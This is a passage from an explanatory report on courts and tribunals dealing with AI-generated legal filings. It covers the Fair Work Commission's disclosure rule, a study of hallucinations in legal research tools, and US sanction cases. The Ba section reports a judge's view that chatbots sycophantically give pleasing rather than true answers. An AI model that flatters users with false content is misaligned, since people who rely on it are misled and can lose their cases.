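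When the court told Ba it suspected he was using AI, he replied that "all of the decisions are made by myself". Judge Catherine Symons inferred that an AI tool had generated the list and that the other documents either did not exist or did not match their descriptions. She dismissed the claim. Carolino (2026) reports in *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim of man who put ‘blind faith’* that she considered his reliance on the list to have come close to contempt of court.

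Unlike Khan, Ba may have had a valid claim. Both companies denied that his case had merit, but Symons did not decide the question, and she wrote that he had lost the chance of a ruling on it through his "blind faith" in an AI "legal expert". Whether a driver is an employee or a contractor is often open to real dispute, and a few genuine documents about his hours and instructions might have helped him more than a list of 38 documents he could not produce.

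Symons attributed part of the danger to a "sycophantic tendency" in language models to produce answers that please the user over answers that are true. The judgment is not evidence of how often that happens, and Ba's conversations with the chatbot might show something else. Symons also recognised why a chatbot would appeal to someone with no lawyer and a different first language. She listed useful tasks for it, including finding out whether a time limit applies to a claim, provided the person can verify the answer independently.

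## The Fair Work Commission's disclosure rule (2026)

On 24 August 2026, five days after the costs order against Khan, the Fair Work Commission published a Guidance Note on generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce new text, images or sound. According to the Commission's announcement, *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026), anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for a case must disclose the use, check the document and, if it is a witness statement, confirm that the evidence is the witness's own. The rule took effect on 20 October and binds employers as well as workers.

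### What parties must do

A party who uses AI to prepare a document must say so in the document and explain how they used it. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) lists legal research, organising facts, translation and editing among the uses to disclose. A party who used AI only to fix spelling, grammar or formatting does not have to disclose it.

The party must also check that every detail is correct and relevant to the case, and state in the document that they have done this. The facts and evidence must exist, and quotations must match their sources. Each case, statute or article must exist and support the point it is cited for. A person must do the checking, so asking a second AI program does not count. The March draft of the rule, the Fair Work Commission's *Guidance Note* (2026), names free sources to check against, including the Commission's own guides to case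 law and AustLII, a database of Australian court decisions.

A witness must confirm that their statement is based on their own knowledge, is in their own words and is true as far as they know. AI may transcribe or translate what the witness said and help with editing, but it may not create the factual content. The Note also tells parties not to enter confidential information about the case, or personal information about other people involved, into public chatbots.

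If a party breaks these rules, the Commission may give the document less weight, disregard it, order the party to pay costs or dismiss the case. Knowingly giving the Commission false information is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) adds that the new forms for individual disputes require everyone to complete a section on AI and declare that they have checked the details, even if they did not use AI.

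### Changes since the March draft

The Commission had published the draft for comment on 24 March. The final text is stricter in several places.

| Subject | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say that AI helped to prepare the document | Also explain how |
| Links to cited cases | Lawyers and paid agents must include them | Union officials and HR advisers who represent a party must too; the Commission recommends them for people representing themselves |
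| Witness statements | The witness's own knowledge, and true | Also the witness's own words |
| AI-written facts in witness statements | The Commission advises against them | The Commission prohibits them |

In *President's statement* (Hatcher, 2026), Justice Adam Hatcher, the Commission's president, asked for views on whether everyone should have to link to the cases they cite. He was concerned that people without lawyers might find this difficult. Requiring links would quickly expose most invented cases, since there would be nothing to link to, but it would do little about real cases that have no bearing on the dispute.

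### What Khan would have had to declare

Khan filed his claim two days after the Commission published the draft, so the rule did not yet apply to him. Under the final version, he would have had to disclose that AI had written his claim form and his later submissions. The Commission would have learned nothing new from this, because the form still contained the program's messages to him.

The duty to check would have come closer to addressing the problem. The High Court cases Khan cited were real, and Easton did not find that he had misstated them, so his submissions might have passed a citation check. But the submissions also had to be relevant, and an argument about when his job ended in April was not. To see this, Khan needed to know that only the date of notice mattered.

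Easton had twice explained the rule to Khan in plain English, and Khan still filed another submission, so an instruction on a form would probably not have stopped him. It might have changed the argument over costs, though. Aldi asked only for what it had spent after Easton's emails. If Khan had declared that he had checked documents he had not read, Aldi would have had grounds to call his conduct unreasonable from an earlier date. Prosecution would have been unlikely, since the offence requires a person to know that the information is false.

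### The growth in claims

The Commission introduced the rule because it was struggling with the number of cases. Until 2023 it normally received just over 30,000 applications a year, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. In the financial year ending in June 2025 it received 44,075. The following year it received 44,039 in only ten months, according to a statement by its general manager, Murray Furlong, in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release*. At that pace it would have received about 53,000 over the full year, which is consistent with Hatcher's figure of more than 70 percent growth in three years.

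In March 2026 Furlong wrote that the staff were processing 57 percent of new applications within three working days, short of the target of 90 percent.

According to Dynamic Business, Hatcher tried ChatGPT by telling it that he had been dismissed and giving it a few facts. In less than ten minutes he had an application ready to file, an estimate of $15,000 to $40,000 in compensation, and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story". The rule on witness statements addresses the danger that a worker in a hurry might sign such a statement without noticing which details the program had added.

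### What applicants told the Commission

The Commission also studied people who had brought unfair dismissal or general protections claims. It ran an anonymous online survey and hired a consultancy, Pivot, to conduct in-depth interviews, according to its *Research with applicants about expectations and experiences*. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* reports that about 40 percent of the applicants surveyed said they had used AI to prepare or manage their case, and 77 percent of those users had used ChatGPT.

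Commission members, who decide the cases, thought AI use was more common, and identified it in 50 to 75 percent of cases in the six months to March 2026. Some applicants may not have admitted using AI or realised that they had, but members largely had to infer its use and may have mistaken a person's stiff, formal prose for a chatbot's. Conciliators, who help the two sides to settle, described applicants who came back from a break with more professional language and a different position. They suspected these applicants were consulting a chatbot during the session.

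People relied on AI partly because it made applying less daunting. It explained the steps, did much of the writing and assessed their chances, which removed some of the doubt that used to make people give up before filing. It also pointed some workers who could not claim unfair dismissal to general protections claims, which have no minimum employment period. The study calls people who accept AI output without examining it "AI-dependent", and found that they tended to overestimate their prospects even when their case had little merit. Khan seems to fit this description.

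### Did AI cause the growth?

Hatcher argues that dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but that this link broke down around the time chatbots became popular and AI-written language began to appear widely in applications. In March, he wrote that one could "reasonably" infer that AI was the principal cause. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that he had gone further in a February speech, calling this "the only reasonable inference".

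Several other things changed in the same years. The Commission took on new kinds of work, including minimum standards for some workers who are not employees, but this cannot explain a rise in ordinary dismissal claims. A court decision known as *Milford* required it to decide some preliminary objections before the parties could try to reach agreement, which slowed the affected cases but gave no one a reason to file. A new online portal may have made filing easier, but the Commission released it only in 2025, after much of the growth had happened. Paid agents, who represent workers for a fee, are another possible cause, but the share of applicants with no representative rose, which is evidence against agents being the main cause.

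Similar patterns elsewhere support Hatcher's view. New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority have both reported them, according to The Next Web's *AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase*. Changes in Australian employment law cannot explain the pattern at either body, although a rising cost of living might affect both of them and the Commission.

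The survey figures are a reason for more caution about the size of the effect. Between July and September 2025 the Commission received 7,692 unfair dismissal and general protections claims. By its own percentages, that was about 2,600 above the three-year average, or roughly a third of the total. If 40 percent of these applicants used AI, about six in seven of those users would have to be people who would not have filed without it for AI to account for the whole excess. For AI to account for half the excess, the share would be about three in seven. Both shares would be lower if AI use was as high as the members estimated. But the three-year average already includes claims written with ChatGPT, so the rise since ChatGPT's release may be larger than this calculation assumes.

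AI is probably the largest single cause, since no other explanation fits both the timing and the types of claim as well. But "the only reasonable inference" is too strong. Many people who used a chatbot had lost a job and would have complained anyway, and a survey of applicants cannot easily show which of them would not have applied without AI.

### Baker v Macquarie University

Some of the extra claims have merit. In August 2026, the month Khan lost, a computing academic named Greg Baker won a permanent part-time job at Macquarie University after using AI to run his own case ([2026] FWC 3054). The ruling was the first under new laws that let casual employees ask to become permanent.

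Baker had taught the same subject every semester since 2023. In October 2025, he was using ChatGPT for career planning when it suggested a part-time post, which would let him apply for research grants. In November, he formally notified the university that he no longer met the definition of a casual employee. The university rejected this, so he took the dispute to the Commission, which heard the case on 12 May 2026, according to Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case*.

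Under section 15A of the Fair Work Act, a casual employee is someone whose employer has made no firm advance commitment to continuing and indefinite work. Baker had a fairly standard casual contract, but he argued that a commitment can also arise from a mutual understanding, which the Commission can infer from how the two sides behave. McNamara (2026) reports in *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* that Commissioner Stephen Crawford agreed. Students depended on their lecturer, so neither side was entirely free to stop offering or accepting work. Baker's hours were regular, the work was likely to continue, and the university also had permanent staff. The university objected that conversion would conflict with its enterprise agreement, the contract covering its workforce, but this argument also failed.

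*Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory* (So, 2026) describes Baker's method. He gave his emails and records of meetings to Claude and the US$200-a-month version of ChatGPT. He also set up AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to look up every citation and reference each day. When the university filed a late submission on the eve of the hearing, he had the agents find its weaknesses. He said his reply took him less than two hours. The March draft describes generative AI as "not capable of reasoning", which was already a poor description of the systems he was using.

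The account of the agents' work comes largely from Baker, who develops AI applications. *Hasta la vista, confidentiality* (Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes the outcome of the case to the evidence rather than the AI-written material. Three years of regular teaching would have been a good argument no matter who made it.

Baker still gave the programs a full record of the facts, had the sources checked and tested his case against the other side's arguments, and Khan apparently did none of these things. Lawyers Weekly's *The rise of the AI-driven modern lawyer* points out that few people could direct agents so precisely, or afford the subscription. But comparing the two cases reveals little about the software, because no preparation could have made up Khan's missing three days, and the most useful advice a program could have given him was not to file.

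Under the new rule, Baker would have to check the sources himself, because his agents' checks would not meet the requirement that a person verify the document. He would also have to consider whether the emails and meeting records contained other people's personal information before uploading them to a public service.

### Is mandatory disclosure worth having?

People who read the question on the form learn that AI can be wrong before they rely on it. Harber and Rafique both escaped punishment partly because they had not known that AI could invent cases, and an applicant who has completed the new form will find that excuse harder to use. The Commission will also be able to count declared AI use in individual disputes and compare it with the number of claims. If people answer honestly, this comparison would test Hatcher's inference better than a survey would.

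Disclosure is less useful for finding errors. If more than half of all cases involve AI, knowing that a particular document involves it does little to help decide which documents to check. People may also not recognise what they have to declare. The March draft exempts search engines that only find existing material, but an AI summary above the search results is new text. A user can miss the difference, as Sarah Forey said she might have done in Ayinde.

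Disclosure could also count against people who need AI most, as Leitch feared in Canada. The Commission has promised that disclosure will not affect how members judge a document's merits if the party follows the rules. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, recognised in its response to the draft, *Guidance Note* (2026), that AI could improve access to justice and save time and money.

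The checking duty is more valuable, but it is hard to meet without legal training. McNamara (2026) reports in *FWC’s guidance note forces applicants to ‘stand behind’ AI* that the barrister Ian Neil praised the rule but doubted that many applicants know the source material well enough to verify it. They can confirm that a case exists, but it is much harder to decide whether the case supports the argument or whether the argument matters, as Buschman's certificate showed.

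The Federal Court, the Federal Circuit and Family Court, and Victoria's Supreme and County Courts also issued rules on AI between April and June 2026. Hall & Wilcox find that these rules address confidential information, as the Commission's does, and also make the person using AI responsible for checking its output. The courts' rules distinguish more sharply than the Commission's between public chatbots and closed systems. The Commission's rule focuses more on people without lawyers, who file a large share of the Commission's cases.

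Hall & Wilcox also observe that the rule applies only once someone has decided to bring a claim, whereas the study found that AI has the most influence before then. The study's longer-term suggestions include stronger eligibility screening. If a form had asked for Khan's start date and date of notice and compared the two, he could have learned on 26 March that he was three days short.

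## United States v. Farris (2026): errors from a research tool sold to lawyers

Most of the false law described so far came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Lawyers can also pay for AI tools that search a legal database before answering. One of these tools, CoCounsel, is part of Westlaw, which many American lawyers use to check whether a case is real. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel to draft two briefs, which contained three false quotations. On 3 April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal (171 F.4th 920).

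### A first draft from CoCounsel

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky. The trial judge found that he had played a leading role in drug trafficking, which added two levels to the score that federal judges use to calculate a recommended sentence. Farris appealed against the increase. He could not afford a lawyer, so the court appointed one at public expense, Steven Howe, who practised under his own name in Williamstown, Kentucky.

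The appeal judges first suspected AI because the file name of the main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then looked up the authorities and found three problems.

| Authority | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines | A quoted sentence says that merely being present, or knowing of the offence, does not make someone a participant | The sentence is not there |
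| United States v. Washington (2013) | The court reversed an increase like Farris's, in words the brief quotes | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation is not there |
| United States v. Anthony (2002) | The court cancelled an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone | The court cancelled it over a counting method irrelevant to Farris; the defendant had admitted supervising others, and the quotation is not there |

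The judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant authority, so Howe had probably not just misattributed real quotations. All three sources exist, so a search for their names would not have revealed the errors. The error about Washington was especially bad because the brief presented a decision against a defendant as one in a defendant's favour.

On 23 February 2026 the court ordered Howe to file a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who had written the briefs and how he had checked them. He answered on time. A member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and Howe had then spent six hours adding to it. He prepared the reply brief the same way, and it repeated two of the false quotations. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he had never before used it this way for an appeal. He accepted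 that AI had produced the errors and that he had failed to check the draft properly.

### What the court did

The three judges credited Howe's candour and noted that no court seemed to have faced misconduct by him before in his 40-year career. They did not fine him, but they sent their opinion to the court's chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings, and to the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association.

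The judges also ordered the clerk to lock the old briefs and appoint a new lawyer, who would file new ones. This kept Farris's appeal from being decided on his lawyer's false statements of law. He still had to wait longer for a ruling on his prison sentence, and the judges thought the lawyer's conduct was worse because the public was paying for Farris's defense.

Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. The court answered that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can produce errors, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". It also held that he could not delegate supervision of the AI's work to staff, and that citing real authorities did not excuse him, because the quotations were false and the arguments misleading.

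The court cited *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), a test of AI research tools from Westlaw's owner and its main competitor, to support its remark about trusted providers. UNC Law Library also mentions Farris alongside the study's results. But the study tested programs that answer legal questions, and did not test how well CoCounsel drafts documents. Farris shows that CoCounsel's drafting went wrong in one case, but not how often that happens.

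### Testing three research tools

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three paid tools between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI draws on LexisNexis's collection of cases, statutes and commentary, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research draws on Westlaw's. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles by the company's lawyers. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, the search-first design described earlier. For comparison, the researchers tested OpenAI's general model GPT-4 without giving it anything to search.

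The researchers preregistered the study by filing their questions with an outside body before running the test, so they could not keep only the questions that the tools got wrong.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Has a state court decided a prisoner's claim "on the merits" if it gave reasons but did not mention federal law? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
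| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

People with legal training graded each answer. They first checked whether it was correct, and a single false statement made it incorrect. If it was correct, they checked whether the sources it cited supported its main points. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites Obergefell v. Hodges, the decision that established the right, is accurate. A "yes" that cites Miranda v. Arizona, which is about police questioning, counts as a hallucination, as does a "no". A "yes" with no citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer.

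A fourth person tested the grading by regrading 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades, and agreed on 85.4 percent of them. That is good agreement for legal questions, but about one grade in seven depended on who was grading.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% |

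GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on a legal research website. (Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the university where most of the researchers worked, gave Westlaw's rate as just over 34 percent in its summary of an earlier version.)

All three paid tools did better than GPT-4 on this measure, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely by not answering. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half for each of the other two tools. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

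The comparison with GPT-4 also has a weakness. The researchers told the model not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and to cite case law, so that its answers would be comparable to those of the legal tools. Such instructions discourage a model from declining to answer, so they may have raised GPT-4's error rate.

The 33 percent rate for Westlaw's tool is the share of answers that contained at least one error, not the share of its text that was false. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. This is only partly reassuring for a lawyer, since a longer answer also takes longer to check.

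The tools did best on the questions with a false premise. They often corrected the user's mistake, and agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6 percent of any tool's hallucinations. This is some evidence against Judge Symons's view, in Ba's case in Australia, that legal errors come mainly from a tendency to please the user. But there were just 22 such questions, and they were the only ones on which the graders counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

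### Why searching first did not prevent the errors

A tool of this kind has to find the right documents and then describe them correctly. The three tools displayed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and infer the probable causes of errors. The researchers could not see which passages had reached the model, and an error could have several causes.

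Sometimes the search found the wrong documents. One question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash, after the airline had filed a motion to dismiss. The legal issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI apparently searched without first identifying it, and retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Khan's submissions in Australia similarly missed the issue, discussing the end of his employment instead of the date of notice. Poor searches contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34 percent of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20 percent of those from Westlaw's tool.

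The search may also find a document on the right subject that no longer states the law. Lexis+ AI wrote that police may make a limited search of a car without a warrant if the driver cannot produce identification. It took this rule from a California case, Arturo D., and cited People v. Lopez in support, but Lopez overruled Arturo D. A court that abolishes a rule usually has to describe it first, so a search for the rule can easily find the decision that ended it. Errors of this type, which include using law from the wrong place or the wrong court, contributed to 38 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23 percent of Westlaw's.

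Westlaw's tool made errors that were harder to detect because, in numerous answers, it stated a rule from an overruled or reversed decision without citing the decision. The researchers suspected that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer also removed the link that would have let readers see that the case was bad law.

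A tool can also find the right document and misstate it. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in Bragg v. Linden Research, a dispute about the online game Second Life, had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created. According to the passage the tool relied on, Linden, the company being sued, had only announced that it would recognise those rights. Reasoning errors like this contributed to 61 percent of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, 49 percent of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 28 percent of those from Lexis+ AI.

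These figures suggest that Lexis+ AI would have gained most from better search, whereas Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents and needed a model that read them more carefully. In four of the ten Westlaw errors that the study prints, the tool stated the opposite of what a court had held, as Howe's brief did with Washington. It is not public whether CoCounsel retrieved Washington and misread it or wrote about the case without retrieving it.

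### What "hallucination-free" meant

The companies had promised greater accuracy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In a February 2024 interview, a Thomson Reuters executive said that searching before answering reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, had written in 2023 that CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

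The disagreement is partly about what counts as a hallucination. The Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only an invented case, statute or regulation. LexisNexis's promise was also narrow. When the company released a new version of Lexis+ AI in 2024, it said it was promising only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that the tool would be perfect. A link can lead to a real document that does not support the answer.

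Magesh and colleagues replied that under such a definition, a tool that cited Brown v. Board of Education in answer to every question would be hallucination-free. In a real example they gave, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and offered Luther v. Locke, a real case. The search had probably matched "Luther" with the plaintiff, William Luther, and "judge" with the same word in the short decision, where it appears nine times.

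The narrow promise is still useful, because a link to a real document prevents errors like Schwartz's in Mata. But it would not have prevented the errors in Farris, where all the authorities were real. Magesh and colleagues consider a real citation with a false description potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because it is harder to spot. They also cite a user's report from early 2024 that Lexis+ AI had listed cases decided in 2025, so even the narrow promise may not always have been kept.

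The researchers also considered several ways the test might have been unfair. They had chosen difficult questions, and they acknowledged that their results do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Only the companies know what lawyers normally ask. The study was meant to test whether searching first had solved the problem, as the marketing claimed, and a set of hard but realistic questions is enough for that.

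Testing Ask Practical Law AI on case law might also seem unfair, because the tool searches only guides and articles. Thomson Reuters did market those materials for general legal research, but the tool's many incomplete answers reflect its small library more than its model. The researchers first tested it without AI-Assisted Research, the larger product, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The company granted access after they published their first results.

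### Newer versions and a new case

All these rates describe products from the spring of 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying them now, since the study appears to cover older versions. Magesh and colleagues say their results do not apply to the new version of Lexis+ AI, and they noticed answers changing during the test. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and Thomson Reuters launched a new product, CoCounsel Legal, in August 2025.

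Newer models should read a retrieved case more accurately, which would help most with the errors most common in Westlaw's tool. They would help less when the search returns the wrong documents. However, Demir cites a finding that the rate of false citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. The current rate for the legal tools could be well below 17 percent, but a lawyer cannot assume so without testing the version in use.

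Such tests are difficult to run because LexisNexis's terms forbid outsiders from sending questions automatically, and people with legal training have to read every answer. The researchers kept half of their data private so that a later test could use questions the models had not seen.

Courts are still dealing with errors from these products. Demir reports that on 2 October 2026, in Mercante v. Tarzia, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted roughly 30 to 40 American cases in Charlotin's database in which a lawyer had used a product sold to lawyers, though most entries do not identify the tool.

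### What a lawyer can know about a tool

The Sixth Circuit expects lawyers to know how their tools can go wrong. Howe could have learned that AI invents quotations, since courts and bar associations had warned about it for years. He would have had more trouble finding out how often CoCounsel did so. When Magesh and colleagues published their study, no legal AI company had released the information about errors that a lawyer would need to judge a particular product.

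Large firms can run their own tests. Paul Weiss, a firm with annual revenue of more than $2 billion, evaluated the legal AI product Harvey but published no figures. A lawyer in a small practice has to rely on the vendor's description or check everything. Leitch worried that law firms could buy more accurate tools than the public can get, and the 2024 results partly support that concern. They also show that subscribers still needed to check the output.

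Checking every statement and citation uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. The researchers still thought the products could be very useful for starting research because they find cases a keyword search might miss. A lawyer who uses one this way reads the cases before writing the argument. Howe began with a finished argument, and a lawyer can easily spend six hours improving a draft without opening the cases it cites.

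In Farris, the check would have been quick. The brief cited page 985 of the printed report for its invented quotation from Washington. The court upheld the increase on pages 983 and 984, just before the cited page.

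## Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (2025–26): concealment and American sanctions

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon sanctioned two lawyers whose side had cited 15 cases that do not exist. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke found that the lead lawyer had then tried to cover this up. In orders of 12 December 2025 and 23 March 2026, Clarke made the two lawyers pay $110,204.38 and dismissed their clients' claims. According to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction*, the payment was still the largest financial penalty among the American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026. The Sixth Circuit was far more lenient with Steven Howe, who explained, when asked, how false quotations had got into his briefs and was not fined.

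### Fifteen cases in three briefs

Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in 2021 over the family's winery. She claimed they had conned their mother into giving it up and sought $12 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Stephen Brigandi, a San Diego lawyer whose son was dating Couvrette's daughter, agreed to represent her side for free. He had no Oregon licence, so he needed the court's permission to appear in this one case (*pro hac vice* admission) and a local lawyer who would "meaningfully participate". Timothy Murphy, who mostly handled landlord-tenant disputes, took that role.

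The invented cases appeared in early 2025, when both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Couvrette's side cited two in its motion of 31 January and seven more in a brief of 4 April. The same day, the brothers' lawyers told the court that the first two did not exist and suggested that AI had made them up. In a third brief four weeks later, Couvrette's side cited six more nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to seven real cases and to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law.

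On 25 April, her side filed a "notice of errata", a list of corrections. Clarke found that it did not acknowledge, explain or amend the passages that relied on the invented cases.

### Deleting the cases and keeping the law

In May the brothers' lawyers sent Brigandi a draft motion for sanctions under Rule 11. He replied that his clients would not agree to sanctions and would answer any motion with another notice of errata. Thiele (2026), in *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties*, calls the resulting changes superficial. The amended briefs of 26 May left out the invented cases but kept, without any source, the statements of law those cases had been cited to support. In one place, Brigandi's side kept a sentence that does not appear in the Restatement and removed only the quotation marks around it.

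A lawyer who discovers that a cited case is fake has to find a real authority for the point or withdraw it. The amended briefs removed the fake citations but kept the points without support, and some of the law in them was still wrong. A judge who read only the new versions would have seen a few unsupported sentences and had no reason to suspect where they came from. "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup", Clarke wrote. The brothers' lawyers had already exposed the fake citations, but Brigandi never explained to the court who had produced them or whether anyone had checked them.

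Brigandi spent most of July 2025 in hospital. Clarke did not doubt this, but gave limited weight to a late statement from Brigandi's doctor because it did not explain Brigandi's later conduct. The hospital stay also began five weeks after the amended briefs.

The brothers' lawyers argued that Couvrette, who had often represented herself in other lawsuits, had probably used AI to draft the briefs. Neither she nor Brigandi offered any evidence against this, and Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes". Rule 11 does not let a judge fine a represented client for a baseless legal argument. Clarke instead dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. He also had grounds to do this because he had warned both sides in December 2024 that further breaches of the court's local rules could end the case.

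If Clarke was right about Couvrette, Brigandi filed a client's research without reading it, as Abid Hussain did in Al-Haroun's case in London. But Clarke inferred Couvrette's role largely from silence, and her side lost a $12 million claim partly because of that inference, though no court had examined the claim on its merits. In July 2026 Brigandi told the court that he had never used AI, which would fit Clarke's theory but does not prove it.

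### How the total was made up

| Amount | Who pays whom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500.00 | Brigandi pays the court | 15 invented cases at $500 each |
| $8,000.00 | Brigandi pays the court | Eight invented quotations at $1,000 each |
| $80,498.72 | Brigandi pays the defendants | 85 percent of their legal fees for dealing with the briefs and seeking sanctions |
| $14,205.66 | Murphy pays the defendants | The other 15 percent |

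Clarke took the penalty amounts for each invented case and quotation from Oregon's state appeals court. Nine days earlier, in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Chief Judge Erin Lagesen (2025) had used that scale to set a $2,000 penalty for a brief containing invented cases, an invented quotation and invented law.

Clarke worried that a fixed penalty alone would not deter anyone. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, and a lawyer might decide that $500 per fake case was worth paying for the time a chatbot saved. He therefore added the defendants' fees, which make up about 86 percent of the total and also repay the people who had to find and expose the false citations. The $5,000 penalty in Mata included no legal fees, so it should be compared with the $15,500 non-fee portion of the $110,204.38 total.

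Murphy said that he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) show that Clarke treated this lack of involvement as the violation. Local counsel do not ordinarily have to verify a visiting lawyer's citations, but they have to contribute more than a signature and a bar number. Clarke had specifically encouraged local counsel to help keep the case within the rules. Murphy admitted having "serious concerns" about Brigandi and Couvrette, but still decided to wait until the briefing was over before withdrawing.

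Brigandi had not paid the $15,500 by 12 June 2026, and the court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt. The plaintiffs also lost a counterclaim, and in July they appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

### False explanations on appeal

Heather Hersh made her own position worse in much the same way. She was appealing to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, on behalf of a colleague whom a trial judge had sanctioned for suing without investigating the facts. Her reply brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. For example, it claimed that an earlier court had reversed a sanction it had upheld. Hersh's side won the appeal, but on 18 February, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) ordered her to pay $2,500.

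Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the false quotations. Two of her other sources were generative AI products. When the court asked her directly, she admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court did not believe her, although a language model can insert new quotations even when asked only to rearrange a text. Hersh never described any step she had taken to check the brief.

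Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if Hersh had been more forthcoming. In June 2025, about three months before Hersh filed the Fletcher brief, a magistrate judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly. The judge imposed no fine, trusting that she had learned to be diligent and candid.

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit imposed the same fine and a much heavier penalty on two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds. Sethi had signed a brief for three asylum seekers that cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists. Rounds noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court that the names were typographical errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*.

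Those cases are real and their names sound similar, but they appear in different volumes and on different pages from those cited, and they do not support the brief's points. Sethi had cited "Lay" on the weight of affidavits, which Lai does not mention, so he also asked to change "affidavits" in the brief to "corroboration". The false citation to Eduardo also appeared in another of Sethi's appeals. A typing error could explain that only if someone had copied it from one brief to the next.

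At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI. Under further questioning he admitted it was "possible". It then emerged that unlicensed law graduates had written the briefs and that no lawyer had read the cases they cited. Both men later accepted that AI was probably the source, but maintained that they had honestly believed the errors were typing errors because their firm prohibited AI.

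The judges inferred that the two men had known better, which is debatable because a lawyer who has not read the cases may not know why they are missing. The finding about Rounds's denials is stronger. He had not written the briefs, so he could not have known that AI was not used in them, and the court held that candour includes admitting uncertainty.

The Ninth Circuit suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said the penalty was severe because of their "repeated failure of candor". They also had to send the order to the client, the opposing lawyer and the presiding judge in each of their pending cases. The suspension probably hurt them more than the fines, because people in California who lose immigration appeals have to take their cases to that court. Their clients had already won a review of the asylum decision in November 2025.

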